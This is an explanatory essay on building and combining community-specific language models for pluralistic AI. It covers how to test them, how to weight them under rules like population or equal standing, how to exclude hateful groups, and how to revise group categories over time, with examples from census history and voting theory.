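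5. Repeat the comparison for each subgroup that members consider important, such as young people or those who have moved away. A subgroup of 100 people gives percentages with a margin of error of about 10 points, so small subgroups need extra recruits.
6. Mix the model's answers with answers that members wrote, hide which is which, and ask other members whether one of them could have written each answer and what is missing. Collect the ratings before any discussion.

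There is no established threshold for refusing a model the group's name. A reasonable starting point is to refuse it if the model closes less than half the gap between the base model's score and the score for the two halves, if it does worse than the base model for any subgroup, or if more than a fifth of any subgroup say it shouldn't carry the name. The fractions are a matter of judgement, but the builder has to fix them before seeing the results.

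Suppose the base model's average divergence is 0.105 and the two halves differ by 0.005. The congregation's model then needs 0.055 or less. If it scores 0.04 overall but 0.12 for members under 30, where the base model scores 0.09, it fails. If the congregation agrees, the builder could release it as a model of "the message board, 2011–2026". Or the builder could collect more text from members under 30, retrain the model and test it on new people. The test needs new people because a model adjusted to suit one sample will do well on that sample whether or not it has improved.

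## Choosing which community models to combine and how to weigh them

Even if a community language model passes its test, whoever combines it with other models still has to decide how much weight to give it. Choosing which models to include is a second decision about who counts, because a group without a model has no influence on the combined answer, and a group with two models may have twice the influence it should.

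Suppose a town council asks three community models whether residents want shops to stay closed on Sundays. The churchgoers' model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the shop workers' model 0.5 and the students' model 0.1. With equal weights, the average is 0.5. The builder then notices that the churchgoers use two like-minded forums, and trains a model on each. The average becomes

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1}{4} = 0.6,$$

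although nobody in the town has changed their mind. With ten such forums it would be 0.8.

If 30% of residents are churchgoers, 30% are shop workers and 40% are students, population weights give $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.46$. Splitting the churchgoers into two forums doesn't change this figure, because the forums share the 30%. The council could therefore hear that residents lean towards closing or towards opening, depending on a choice it may not know about.

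### Duplicate options and duplicate voters

Voting theorists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s. In 1987, Tideman introduced a property called "independence of clones", which a voting rule has if adding a near-copy of an existing option doesn't change the result. The Borda count gives each voter's last choice no points, the next one up one point, and so on. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) point out in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that this rule isn't independent of clones.

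Suppose three of five voters prefer plan A to plan B, and the other two prefer B. Under the Borda count, which gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option, A wins by 3 points to 2. If somebody adds B2, a slightly worse copy of B that every voter ranks just below B, then A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and B2 gets 2, so B wins. Procaccia and colleagues show that the standard way of training on human preferences is closely related to the Borda count and is also sensitive to near-copies.

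The models in a pool are more like voters than options, though, and duplicate voters need different treatment from duplicate options. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) distinguishes independence of clones from "false-name-proofness", which is protection against one voter acting under several names. Two people who agree still count as two, so the churchgoers' two forums together have a claim to more weight than one forum of 500 if each has 500 different members, but not if the same 500 people use both. A builder therefore needs to check how far the memberships overlap, because similar output from two models doesn't show whether they represent the same people.

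Berriaud and colleagues propose a way to make near-copies share weight when similarity is a matter of degree. Their main example is a news feed that somebody floods with paraphrases of one claim, but the method also works on a pool:

1. Choose a measure of distance between models and a maximum threshold, say 0.5.
2. At each threshold up to the maximum, link every pair of models that are no further apart than the threshold.
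3. Treat models with exactly the same links as one class. Give each class an equal share and divide it equally among the models in the class.
4. Average the resulting weights over all thresholds.

Suppose the two churchgoer models are 0.1 apart and every other pair is more than 0.5 apart. For the first fifth of the thresholds, the method treats all four models as separate and gives each a quarter of the weight. For the rest, it groups them into three classes, so the churchgoers share a third. On average the churchgoers get about 0.37 of the weight between them, and the council's figure rises from 0.5 to 0.52 instead of 0.6. With ten churchgoer models, each 0.1 from the others, the council's figure would be 0.56 instead of 0.8, and adding more copies at that distance could not raise it above 0.58.

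The weights depend on how the builder measures distance between communities, and Berriaud and colleagues say people should choose that measure openly and agree on it. If the builder measures distance by opinion, two separate peoples who happen to agree will share the weight of one. Measuring distance by shared members avoids this.

### Weights that nobody set

*Modular Pluralism* uses a pool of community models in three ways, but only averaging the models' answers involves explicit weights. When the larger model instead summarises all the comments, it also determines how much of each to use. It reflected 57.7% of the comments from the Reddit models and 44.7% of those from the news models, so the Reddit models had more influence even though nobody chose to give them more. The researchers suggest that the Reddit comments were more distinctive.

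When the larger model picks a single comment, that comment gets all the weight. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested how easily contributors can exploit this. In one method, a language model reads contributors' descriptions of their models and sends each question to the model that seems most suitable. With two malicious models in a pool of eight, accuracy fell by up to 73%, because most questions went to a malicious one. Someone who contributed many copies of one model could also take over such a system completely. Methods that combined all the models held up much better.

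### What the pool did for Americans and Nigerians

*Modular Pluralism* reported the system's match with national surveys separately for seven countries. These are the Jensen–Shannon distances for two of them (lower is better), with the original six political models:

| Larger model | US, no pool | US, with pool | Nigeria, no pool | Nigeria, with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B, not chat-tuned | 0.283 | 0.217 | 0.274 | 0.296 |
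| LLaMA2-13B, chat-tuned | 0.294 | 0.228 | 0.324 | 0.311 |
| OpenAI's davinci-002 | 0.329 | 0.237 | 0.322 | 0.266 |
| ChatGPT | 0.408 | 0.288 | 0.423 | 0.321 |

On average, the pool reduced the distance by 25.8% for the United States, the largest gain of the seven, and by 9.3% for Nigeria, the smallest. For the model in the first row, the pool worsened the fit to Nigerians. Before the pool, that model had matched Nigerians slightly better than Americans, and prompting it to answer as someone from Nigeria and reflect diverse views had reduced the distance for Nigeria to 0.260.

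The researchers attribute the uneven gains to their corpora, which are mostly American. The weights probably contributed too. According to the appendix, they were uniform by default, so a model trained on right-leaning American news got a sixth of the total weight in estimating what Nigerians think.

To broaden the pool, the researchers trained one "cultural" model per continent. With ChatGPT as the larger model, these cultural models alone matched world opinion no better than the six models of American politics. The distance averaged across countries was 0.322 with the cultural models and 0.316 with the political ones. Using both sets lowered it to 0.300.

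A bigger pool can also do better just by being bigger. The divergence between an average of several distributions and the survey is never more than the average of their separate divergences, so mixing in more answers often helps even if none of them matches the survey well. A more informative experiment kept the six political models and added one cultural model. The Asian model cut the distance by 5.2% on average for Japan and India, and the African model cut it by 6.7% for Nigeria and Kenya. The fit for other countries stayed about the same, which suggests that each new model contributed something specific to its region. Adding a seventh model on an unrelated subject would have been a useful control.

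The gain is still modest. If it applied to the worst case in the table, it would lower 0.296 to about 0.276, roughly that model's result without any pool.

### What "African culture" was made from

The cultural models were trained on *CultureBank*, a collection of about 23,000 short descriptions of customs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) built half of it from 720,000 English-language TikTok comments on posts tagged "#culturaldifference" or "#cultureshock", and the other half from Reddit comments they found with cultural keywords.

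Shi and colleagues used language models to extract claims about named groups from the comments, clustered similar claims with an algorithm, and dropped clusters with fewer than five claims. They then instructed another model to summarise each remaining cluster, keeping only the dominant opinion where people disagreed. Each summary also has an agreement score, the share of claims in the cluster that support it.

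One entry describes South Africans as frustrated at having to calculate prices and taxes separately, but its agreement score is 0.1. A builder who trains on the description without the score would teach the model a complaint that most of the comments contradicted.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people often post about a culture when something surprises them, so ordinary life is underrepresented. The tags also attract visitors and emigrants, whose comments may describe a group they don't belong to. On TikTok, 12.9% of entries concern etiquette and 7.8% food, but only 0.7% concern religious practice. Knowing who tips and who eats sweets on Saturdays probably wouldn't help much in predicting answers about government or abortion.

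African material also seems to be scarce. *Exploring Culturally Informed AI Assistants* (2025) filtered CultureBank for entries about the Black and African diaspora and got 130 questions from the Reddit half and 141 from the TikTok half, a little over 1% of each. A search for African countries would give different counts, but these indicate the scale. Even *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a human-written test specifically about African cultures, covers 15 languages in 12 countries and leaves out many of the continent's thousands of languages and cultural groups. Datasets drawn from Reddit, X or Wikipedia also mostly reflect Western, male, urban and digitally literate people, according to *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025).

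So "African culture" here means what English-speaking TikTok and Reddit users wrote about people from African countries, mostly their everyday customs. English is an official language in both Nigeria and Kenya, so the 6.7% gain may not extend to Senegal or Mozambique.

Other builders can reuse a pool of community models without reconsidering these choices. Shetty and colleagues used both the political and the cultural models for their health questions, though nobody had chosen either set with patients in mind.

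### Four rules for weights

The table applies four rules to the Sunday question. The square-root rule is one way to give small groups extra weight. The weights for stake are invented: 60% for shop workers, whose Sundays are at issue, 30% for churchgoers and 10% for students.

| Rule | "Yes" with three models | After splitting the churchgoers in half |
|---|---|---|
| Equal standing | 0.50 | 0.60 |
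| Population | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Square root of population | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Stake | 0.58 | 0.58 if the two forums share the 30% |

**Population.** Weighting each group by its share of the population is the right rule for estimating what that population thinks, but Wu and Bodhwani set two conditions. Each person must belong to exactly one group, and the weights must match that division. If some students also work in shops, weighting by membership counts them twice. To avoid this, a builder needs either a separate model for people who are both or a rule that assigns each person to one group. The six original models in *Modular Pluralism* fail the first condition because someone can read right-leaning news and also post on non-political forums, so no census could supply their weights.

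*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) makes population shares a formal requirement for training on preferences and adds a limit on manipulation. Under the strictest version, a group that misreports its preferences can't raise the probability of its favourite answer above its share of the population. A plain weighted average limits manipulation in a similar way. If the students' model gave 0 instead of 0.1, the result would fall by only 0.04.

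The drawback is that small groups have almost no influence. A community that makes up 0.2% of the population can move the average by at most 0.002, even on a question about its own land.

**Equal standing.** Some groups deal with one another as equals whatever their size. Iwi are independent of one another, and India and Tuvalu each have one vote in the United Nations General Assembly. Giving each group's model equal weight works if something like a treaty or a recognised government, rather than the builder's convenience, determines what counts as one group. Forums have nothing like this, and any user can start another. Weighting continents equally would be especially odd, since a resident of Oceania would count about a hundred times as much as a resident of Asia.

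The people most affected by a decision have a good claim to more say in it, and sometimes so do the people who know most about it. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) gives the example of software that looks for cancer cells, where doctors' votes should count for more than ethicists'. It also warns that project managers add their own judgement when they set weights, even equal ones.

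*The Last Vote* (2025) offers a formula for seven groups, including regulators, industry and affected communities. Each gets a score $u_k$ that depends partly on its expertise and on how much the matter affects it, and the weights are

$$w_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}.$$

When all groups have equal scores, each gets a weight of 14%. Raising one group's score by 1 increases its weight to 31%, and raising it by 2 increases its weight to 55%. Whoever decides how many points expertise is worth therefore has more power than most of the groups.

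Affected people can help set the rule. *The Right to AI* (2025) describes WeBuildAI, a project in which donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organizations together designed a system for allocating donations, and reported more trust in it afterwards. The system used the Borda count to combine each party's ranking of the alternatives. Near-identical options can change the result of a Borda count, so anyone who copies the system should merge them first.

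**Extra weight for small groups.** A builder can also choose a compromise between equal standing and population. The European Parliament does this with seats, giving small countries more per resident than large ones. But any such compromise rewards splitting. Suppose a group of size $n$ gets weight in proportion to $f(n)$. Splitting it into parts of size $a$ and $b$ leaves the result alone only if

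$$f(a) + f(b) = f(a+b),$$

and if this holds for groups of every size, then $f(n) = cn$, which is the population rule. Under the square-root rule, two halves together have about 1.4 times the raw weight of the whole, so a builder who uses it has to fix the list of groups beforehand.

The choice should depend on what the builder claims about the output. A figure described as what residents think is accurate only if the models are weighted by population. If the aim is to advise on a decision, weighting by stake is easier to defend, provided the builder publishes the weights and shows how the answer changes under another rule. In either case, users should also see each group's answer, because an average of 0.5 could come from three groups that are all undecided or, as here, from groups that strongly disagree.

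### How a group gets into the pool

Weighting can't help a group that has no model in the pool, so how models are chosen matters more than how they are weighted. In *Modular Pluralism*, the researchers chose the groups. For the 2026 follow-up, Feng and colleagues asked 236 researchers to contribute models and received 61, with the University of Washington supplying the most. They kept the 32 that scored best on a mix of tasks that included mathematics and general knowledge.

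That is a reasonable way to choose assistants, but it would be a poor way to choose community models, because a small people's model could be dropped for being bad at algebra. A model's score on its own also had no consistent relation to how much it improved the combined system. Variety did help, with pools of eight different models beating pools of one model repeated eight times by 14.5% on average.

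Feng and colleagues acknowledge that all their contributors were academics, that "participation" meant consenting to the use of a finished model, and that they ran the system themselves. They leave who may contribute, and who decides on uses, to future work. An open invitation mainly reaches groups that already have engineers. A builder who wants a balanced pool should first list the groups the question concerns, then pay for models for those that can't make their own, and publish the names of any groups still missing.

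### Excluding a hateful community

*Modular Pluralism* recognises in its ethics statement that hateful fringe communities might also want representation, and it asks users to make sure that no community model is "specially engineered for malicious purposes". This condition rules out a model built to do harm, but not an accurate model of a sincere white supremacist forum, because that model would be hateful without being engineered to be.

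Fraser's test of equal standing, which denies recognition to groups whose demands would subordinate other people, is a better basis for excluding groups. It depends on what a group wants to do to others rather than on how unpopular or offensive its views are. But somebody has to apply the test, and critics can fairly object that the builder then decides which values are reasonable, in a system meant to stop one company's values from prevailing.

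The usual measures of success can't show whether a builder was wrong to exclude a view. Wu and Bodhwani define coverage as the share of people's views that a model includes, and validity as the share of a model's views that people support or regard as defensible. Suppose people hold five views on a question and the builder excludes one. Whether or not the exclusion was justified, a system that gives the other four now scores 4 out of 4 on coverage instead of 4 out of 5, and a system that gives all five drops to 4 out of 5 on validity.

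Automatic filters can also exclude views before anybody discusses them. Shi and colleagues removed text that a moderation tool scored above a low threshold of 0.2 for profanity, insult or any of four other categories. Rules for weights do not prevent this, because they apply only to what is already in the pool. Berriaud and colleagues require every post to keep some weight, which they call "non-censorship", but this rule does not cover posts that a moderator has deleted.

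The builder can avoid part of the difficulty by deciding separately for each use whether to include a hateful group's model. When the system averages answers, users see a percentage and never read the hateful comments behind it, and leaving the group out makes the percentage wrong. Suppose the group is 5% of a population and all its members want to ban a minority's places of worship, as do 10% of everyone else. True support is 14.5%, but a pool without the group reports 10%. The minority has good reason to want the higher, accurate figure. When a user asks the system to answer as the group would, it produces the group's propaganda in full, and the public loses very little if the system refuses.

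For uses where exclusion is justified, the builder shouldn't decide alone which communities to exclude. The other communities in the pool shouldn't have a veto either, since rivals would use it against one another. An independent panel that includes people from the groups under attack could apply a published test, give reasons and hear appeals. Users should be able to see which communities the panel has turned away. The builder would still choose the first panel, so this only partly answers the objection.

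That remaining power is less dangerous if the test for excluding models is narrow. A panel could exclude only models of groups that call for violence against people, or for their expulsion, because of who they are. It would then admit a church that opposes same-sex marriage, although many people regard that position as a denial of equality and Fraser's test might well count against it. Admitting the church seems right for a pool meant to show what people disagree about, because millions hold its view and an answer without it would misrepresent the dispute. The builder can still block any output that abuses gay people.

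## Keeping the group categories open to change after release

The builder who divided a town into churchgoers, shop workers and students only needed three labels to advise the council about Sunday closing. For a question about buses, the builder might have divided the town differently. Yet the labels could easily outlast the question:

1. The builder publishes the survey answers as a dataset, with one label for each resident. The staff's doubts about where to put warehouse workers don't appear in it.
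2. Researchers turn the dataset into a benchmark that scores models on how well they predict the three groups' answers. A model that divides the town in any other way can't get a score.
3. A company adds "answer as a shop worker" to a product menu.
4. Other builders train on the labelled data because that is cheaper than asking residents again.
5. Residents meet the labels in products and news reports and begin to describe themselves by them.

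Builders already reuse one another's labels, as Feng and colleagues did with the six political corpora and Shetty and colleagues did with the resulting models. Mwesigwa (2025) points out in *Against 'softmaxing' culture* that most papers in recent surveys of culture and AI use methods such as Hofstede's dimensions and the World Values Survey. The best evidence for the last step comes from the history of official statistics.

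### Why nobody notices the original choice

Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, studied classification systems ranging from disease codes to racial registers. They found that as organizations build one system on top of another, people take the original choice of categories for granted and stop seeing it as political. Changing a category then becomes difficult because so much depends on it. They consider categories unavoidable, although each one favours some point of view and excludes another. They ask who controls the link between a person and a label, and whether anyone can undo it.

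Bowker and Star's starkest case is apartheid. South Africa's Population Registration Act of 1950 required officials to assign everyone to a racial group, starting with the 1951 census returns. The label determined where a person could live and work. Different laws could also classify the same person differently. A child with an Indian father and an African mother might grow up in an Indian area, then have to leave home at sixteen to live as an African. Vic Wilkinson, a jazz musician from Cape Town, had crossed the official race lines five times by age fifty. Bowker and Star call this twisting of people's lives by categories "torque".

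The South African state enforced its labels with police and prisons. Nobody enforces a chatbot's menu that way, so a label that Americans were free to ignore is a closer parallel.

### How "Hispanic" spread

In the 1960s, Mexican Americans, Puerto Ricans and Cubans in the United States mostly didn't want to be grouped together, the sociologist Cristina Mora says in GBH's *Who Put the Hispanic in Hispanic Heritage Month* (2017). The 1960 census had no category that covered all three. In some southwestern states, the Census Bureau counted people whose surnames were on a list it had compiled from the Mexico City and San Juan phone books. In 1970 it asked a sample of households whether they were of Spanish origin, and activists complained of a huge undercount.

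The Nixon administration then pressed the bureau to create an advisory board, which debated what to call the group. Some members proposed "brown", but that could also have meant Filipinos or Native Americans. "Latin American" sounded too foreign. Not everyone loved "Hispanic", but many Latinos in the administration supported it, and it appeared on the 1980 census form.

The bureau asked advocacy groups and broadcasters for help. The National Council of La Raza held town halls to explain the new category, and the company that later became Univision ran a day-long telethon about the census. After the results came out, advocacy groups used them to argue for school funding. Univision published a marketing manual that presented income figures as "Hispanic buying power" and used the census data in pitches to McDonald's and Kellogg's. The label had gone from a form to a dataset to a product, and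 the town's labels might do the same.

In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 4,923 Hispanic adults, 61% considered being Hispanic extremely or very important to how they think about themselves, and 84% had at some time described themselves by a broad term such as Hispanic or Latino. But 35% most often used their place of origin or heritage alone, and another 18% combined it with "American". About three-quarters said that Hispanics in the United States have many different cultures. People therefore use the new, broad label alongside the older ones. These figures probably overstate how widely people with Latin American ancestry identify with the new label, because a survey of Hispanic adults will miss those who no longer use it.

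Scholars and commentators disagree about how far the state created this identity. Mora's book on the subject credits activists, bureaucrats and the media. In *The Invention of Hispanics*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Gonzalez (2019) treats the category as an invention and argues that the identity politics around it did not emerge organically. But Gonzalez recounts that when the 1930 census classified Mexican Americans as a race, community leaders protested and had the classification changed back to white.

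That reversal supports Mora's view, since a census category failed when the people it described opposed it and succeeded fifty years later when advocacy groups and a television company supported it. But the two episodes differ in many other ways, and nobody knows how strong a shared identity would be today if the census had never included such a category. The history is still a warning to builders that a label is more likely to last once organizations depend on it for money or influence.

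### People who change in response to a label

People may change because experts have classified them, and the experts then have to revise the classification. The philosopher Ian Hacking calls this the "looping effect" in *Making Up People*, published in the London Review of Books. Around 1970, for example, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality. Patients at first had two or three personalities each, but within a decade the average was 17. Hacking wrote in 1986 that there could never be "split" bars for such patients, as there were gay bars, but he visited one in 1991.

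Sceptics and believers still argue about whether multiple personality disorder existed before the diagnosis. Hacking thinks both can accept a more modest claim, that in 1955 people did not experience themselves or deal with family and employers as multiples, and in 1985 some did. Clinics, training weekends and television talk shows helped the diagnosis spread. Patients in therapy also had far more reason to accept a label than someone who picks one from a menu.

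A community language model could create a loop of its own if members imitate it and the builder later trains on their posts. Suppose 60% of a forum's posts take one side of a dispute, and the model always gives that side. Each year a fraction $c$ of new posts repeats the model's answer, and the rest keep the previous year's balance because newcomers learn from what they read. If $s_t$ is the majority side's share in year $t$, then

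$$s_{t+1} = (1-c)\,s_t + c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1 - s_t = (1-c)^t\,(1-s_0).$$

With $c = 0.2$, the minority's share of posts falls from 40% to about 20% in three years, even if no argument has persuaded anyone. A model that presented both sides in proportion would leave the balance at 60–40, which is another reason to test models for flattening. These numbers are invented, and no one has measured $c$ for a real forum.

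### Do language models narrow how groups write?

General models make people's writing more alike while people are using them. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to write an email asking a boss for leave. They randomly assigned some participants to receive autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o.

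The average similarity between Indian and American texts, on a measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A classifier identified the writer's country with 90.6% accuracy without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the email task, which wasn't about food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The suggestions also moved Indians' writing toward unaided American writing more than they moved Americans' writing toward unaided Indian writing, though both effects were small.

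One Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who wrote with suggestions from GPT-4o, mentioned lamps and fireworks but also "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi.

About half the characters in the Indians' assisted texts came from GPT-4o, so the result partly reflects how similar GPT-4o's texts are to each other. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether people went on writing differently without suggestions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomized trials in which models also influenced the views and judgments people expressed. Academic writing shows a similar trend. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that traces of authors' native languages are weaker in recent abstracts, and that having a model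 rewrite the abstracts weakens them further. The rewriting result is an upper bound on the effect in practice, since many authors don't use a model or use one only for parts of a text.

Claims that whole forums have converged need more caution. An earlier study by Liu suggested that conservatives on r/AskConservatives began to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while liberals on r/AskALiberal changed much less. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, traced this difference mostly to comment length. Lengthening the same comments from 10 words to 150 raised the similarity score by eight times the reported shift. Once they accounted for length, the difference between the forums disappeared. This problem is unlikely to explain the results from the Indian and American experiment, where the texts were of similar length.

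No published experiment appears to have tested whether a community language model changes how the community's own members write or see themselves. A builder could run one by randomly assigning members of a congregation to use the congregation's own model, a general assistant or neither for two months. Everyone would then write, without help, about what the congregation believes. If those who had used the congregation's model wrote more alike than the others, that would be direct evidence of narrowing.

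### When a category becomes too rigid

Mwesigwa calls the general tendency "softmaxing" culture, after the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. Mwesigwa objects that people mistake what is statistically probable for what is culturally appropriate. This mistake is common, though the metaphor is loose, because softmax can reproduce a group's real frequencies as well as exaggerate them.

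Mwesigwa proposes that evaluations begin by asking "when is culture?" instead of "what is culture?" For example, being a shop worker may matter a lot to someone's view of Sunday closing but hardly at all to their view of vaccines. Mwesigwa gives no test for when a category matters, but a model builder could compare members' views with outsiders' on each topic and offer the category only for topics where they differ.

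Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, defines a related failure called ontological flattening. It concerns the categories a system uses, whereas flattening in the usual sense concerns its answers. Mushkani sets four conditions for it:

1. The original concept is contested, or its meaning depends on context or history.
2. The system fixes it as a restricted category, proxy, averaging rule or test target.
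3. Disagreement, uncertainty or context disappears, or the system treats it as noise.
4. The people affected have no meaningful way to challenge or revise the choice.

This differs from bias, which means wrong or uneven results within a given set of labels. Better data may fix a model that predicts shop workers' opinions badly, but even accurate predictions wouldn't address the complaint of warehouse workers who don't consider themselves shop workers. Mushkani also accepts that every system has to simplify. A simplification is legitimate if its scope is limited, its reasons and known dissent are recorded, and the people affected can appeal or revise it.

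Mushkani's main example is an image generator. For *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) worked with 30 community organizations in Montreal to adapt it to residents' ideas of inclusive public spaces. In six workshops, 28 participants looked at photographs of real places and produced 634 concepts. Merging similar concepts left 35, and another workshop and 34 interviews reduced these to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Clear signs were placed under accessibility, welcoming signs under invitingness and multilingual signs under inclusivity.

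Participants compared pairs of images using a slider with a neutral midpoint. For training, the team combined judgments on several criteria by majority vote into a single choice between the two images. In a final test of 2,200 comparisons, 700 favoured the adapted model, 300 favoured the original and about 1,100 were neutral. The adapted model won 32% of all comparisons and 70% of the non-neutral ones. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation that covers the project, treats neutral answers as possible signs of ambiguity or conflicting values and keeps them for analysis.

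This is at most a mild case of ontological flattening. It meets the first two conditions but only part of the third, because the neutral answers are still in the data even though the training labels leave them out. Residents helped create the six criteria and considered them comprehensive enough, but it isn't clear whether residents can revise them now. Mushkani, who led the original study, offers the case as an illustration and acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that auditing a system with this framework improves it.

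### A procedure for revision

Bowker and Star recommend classifications that keep traces of how people made them. Mushkani's audit asks for similar records, along with a way to act on them. A builder could combine the two as follows, with time limits to suit the project:

1. Record why each category exists, who proposed it, which alternatives the builder rejected and which questions it is meant for. Publish this with the dataset, so that other builders receive the doubts along with the labels.
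2. Keep dissent. Let people answer "neither" or "it depends", report how many do, and attach a short statement from any subgroup that rejects the category.
3. Set a review date, perhaps two years after release, and list events that would bring it forward, such as a group changing its name or a forum changing its membership.
4. Let members contest the category or leave it. A named person should answer each objection within a month, and a panel that includes members should be able to order a change. Anyone should be able to remove the label from their own profile, whether or not they also withdraw their data.
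5. Define when to retire the model. Reasons could include a lapsed authorization, a failed repeat of the original test or a missed review. The builder should then remove it from menus, tell known users and keep the definition and past results in an archive.

A forum's membership can change a lot. Liu and Shu found that people who first commented after December 2022 wrote 73% of the later comments on r/AskConservatives. A model trained on posts from 2022 would still carry the forum's name, although mostly different people now write there.

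The fourth step depends on who has the power to decide. Mushkani distinguishes consultation, which lets people speak, from a right to pause a release, veto a use or require a review. Without such a right, changing a category can take a political campaign, as it did when American psychiatrists stopped classifying homosexuality as an illness only after vigorous lobbying by gay and lesbian activists. The panel should include people who reject the category as well as the group's leaders, who may like it as it is. Panel members should be paid, since Mushkani warns that repeated consultation can become a burden of unpaid work.

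A builder can't recall every copy of a dataset, but a version number and expiry date on the label would at least show later users when their copy is out of date.

### Splitting "shop workers" in two

Suppose warehouse workers object at the first review that nobody in the town calls them shop workers. They work for the same supermarkets as the shop-floor staff, but they rely on extra pay for Sunday shifts. The builder kept each person's job in the survey data and can therefore separate the two groups' answers.

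| Group | Share of residents | For Sunday closing at launch | For Sunday closing at review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop-floor staff | 18% | 66% | 70% |
| Warehouse workers | 12% | 26% | 20% |
| "Shop workers" together | 30% | 50% | 50% |

The original model's figure of 0.5 was right both times, but it did not show a gap that grew from 40 points to 50. Renaming the category "retail workers" would address the complaint about the name but still leave the gap hidden. The panel decides to split the category instead, because the two groups differ on the question the pool was built to answer.

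The builder trains two models, tests each on people who weren't in its training data, and retires the old one. With population weights, the council's overall figure stays at 0.46. With equal weights, the split alone would lower it from 0.50 to 0.475, so the builder has to settle the weights first. Companies that offer "shop worker" on a menu get three months to replace it.

Café staff, whom the builder had counted as students, then ask to join the shop-floor staff. They make up 6% of residents, and half of them favour closing. Adding them brings the group's support to 65%.

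### The objection that revision destroys comparability

Anyone who compares the published figures for shop-floor staff will now see 66% at launch and 65% at review, and will probably conclude that little has changed. In fact, support among the original group rose by four points. The builder can separate the two effects by calculating the result under both definitions at the review. If $Y_1$ is support at launch and $Y_2$ is support at review, then

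$$Y_2^{\text{new}} - Y_1^{\text{old}} = \left(Y_2^{\text{old}} - Y_1^{\text{old}}\right) + \left(Y_2^{\text{new}} - Y_2^{\text{old}}\right).$$

The one-point fall combines a real rise of four points with a five-point drop caused by the new definition. This calculation takes little work if the builder has kept the individual answers. If only group averages remain, the builder has to start a new series and tell users not to compare it with the old one.

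Being able to compare data over time often matters to the groups themselves. In 1997 the US government decided to let people choose more than one race in federal data collection. Multiracial Americans and their families had marched in Washington for the change, but many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed it. According to Bowker and Star, these groups feared losing distinctions that were important for policy. That is a serious worry, because an advocacy group would struggle to show that schools are failing its children if the definition of the group changed every year.

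The objection is a good reason to avoid constantly revising the categories and to make sure old results can still be calculated after each change. It is a weaker reason to keep the categories fixed, because a group's members can change while its name stays the same. Figures for "r/AskConservatives" in 2022 and 2025 look comparable but mostly describe different commenters.

How quickly a builder should revise a category depends on its use. If people rely on it to track discrimination or school results, it should change rarely, and the old and new versions should overlap for a year. A persona on a chatbot's menu isn't used to track figures over time, so if members of the group object to its name, the builder can change it within days.
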